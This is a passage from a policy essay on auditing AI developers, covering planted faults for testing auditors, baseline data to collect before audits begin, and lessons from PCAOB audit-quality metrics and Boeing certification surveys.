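But the planted faults can only be ones that somebody has thought of, so auditors who catch them all may still miss a danger that no one has imagined. If the faults were mostly paperwork errors, such as missing signatures, a ritual audit would look excellent. Most of the faults should therefore concern the models and their safeguards. The state would also have to know about the exercise in advance, and the developer would have to remove every fault before releasing a model or publishing a document.

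### What to record before 2028

Without data from before the audits begin, nobody will be able to tell what the mandate changed, because it takes effect for all the covered companies on the same day and they can't be compared with one another.

Financial auditing shows how hard this is to repair later. van Raak and Thürheimer note that researchers in that field still rely on indirect measures of doubtful validity because they can't get the audit firms' own data. The PCAOB tried to address the problem by consulting on indicators of audit quality in 2015, but it didn't formally propose a rule until April 2024, according to its *Docket 041*. In the final rule, *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024), the board observed that many large firms already published figures voluntarily, but that these had no common definitions and seldom included the figures investors wanted most, those on individual audits.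 The board withdrew the rule less than three months later, in February 2025, as the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) records. The accountants' professional body, which had warned that the rule would harm investors and markets, called the withdrawal "the right one", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*.

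AI auditors have no such established practice to defend yet. During 2027, developers, auditors and the state could agree on definitions and start recording:

- when each test of a dangerous capability came into use, when staff first judged it inadequate and when they replaced it
- near misses, including those that hurt nobody, and who noticed them
- planned launch dates and safeguards, with the reason for each change
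- corrections to published safety claims, the nearest thing AI has to a restatement
- how outside assessors divide their hours between documents and direct tests
- how many planted faults today's voluntary assessments find
- whether safety staff and assessors feel under pressure, from an anonymous survey

The survey is cheap and can reveal a lot. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys of Boeing employees who certified aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator, in which 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern.

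Some of the baseline data may be collected anyway. The Act's duty to report incidents has no delayed start date of its own, so it should apply from January 2027. That would provide one year of figures before the audits begin, though only for the Act's narrow list of incidents. *Comprehension Audits* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving embedded auditors access to their internal systems. Its pilot would involve about two audits a week for three months and take 132 hours of the company's staff time. A pilot of that size could include a first round of planted faults.

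The proposal concedes that serious failures may be too rare to show whether its audits work. It also concedes that an audit might find no gaps either because the staff are well informed or because the audit is useless.
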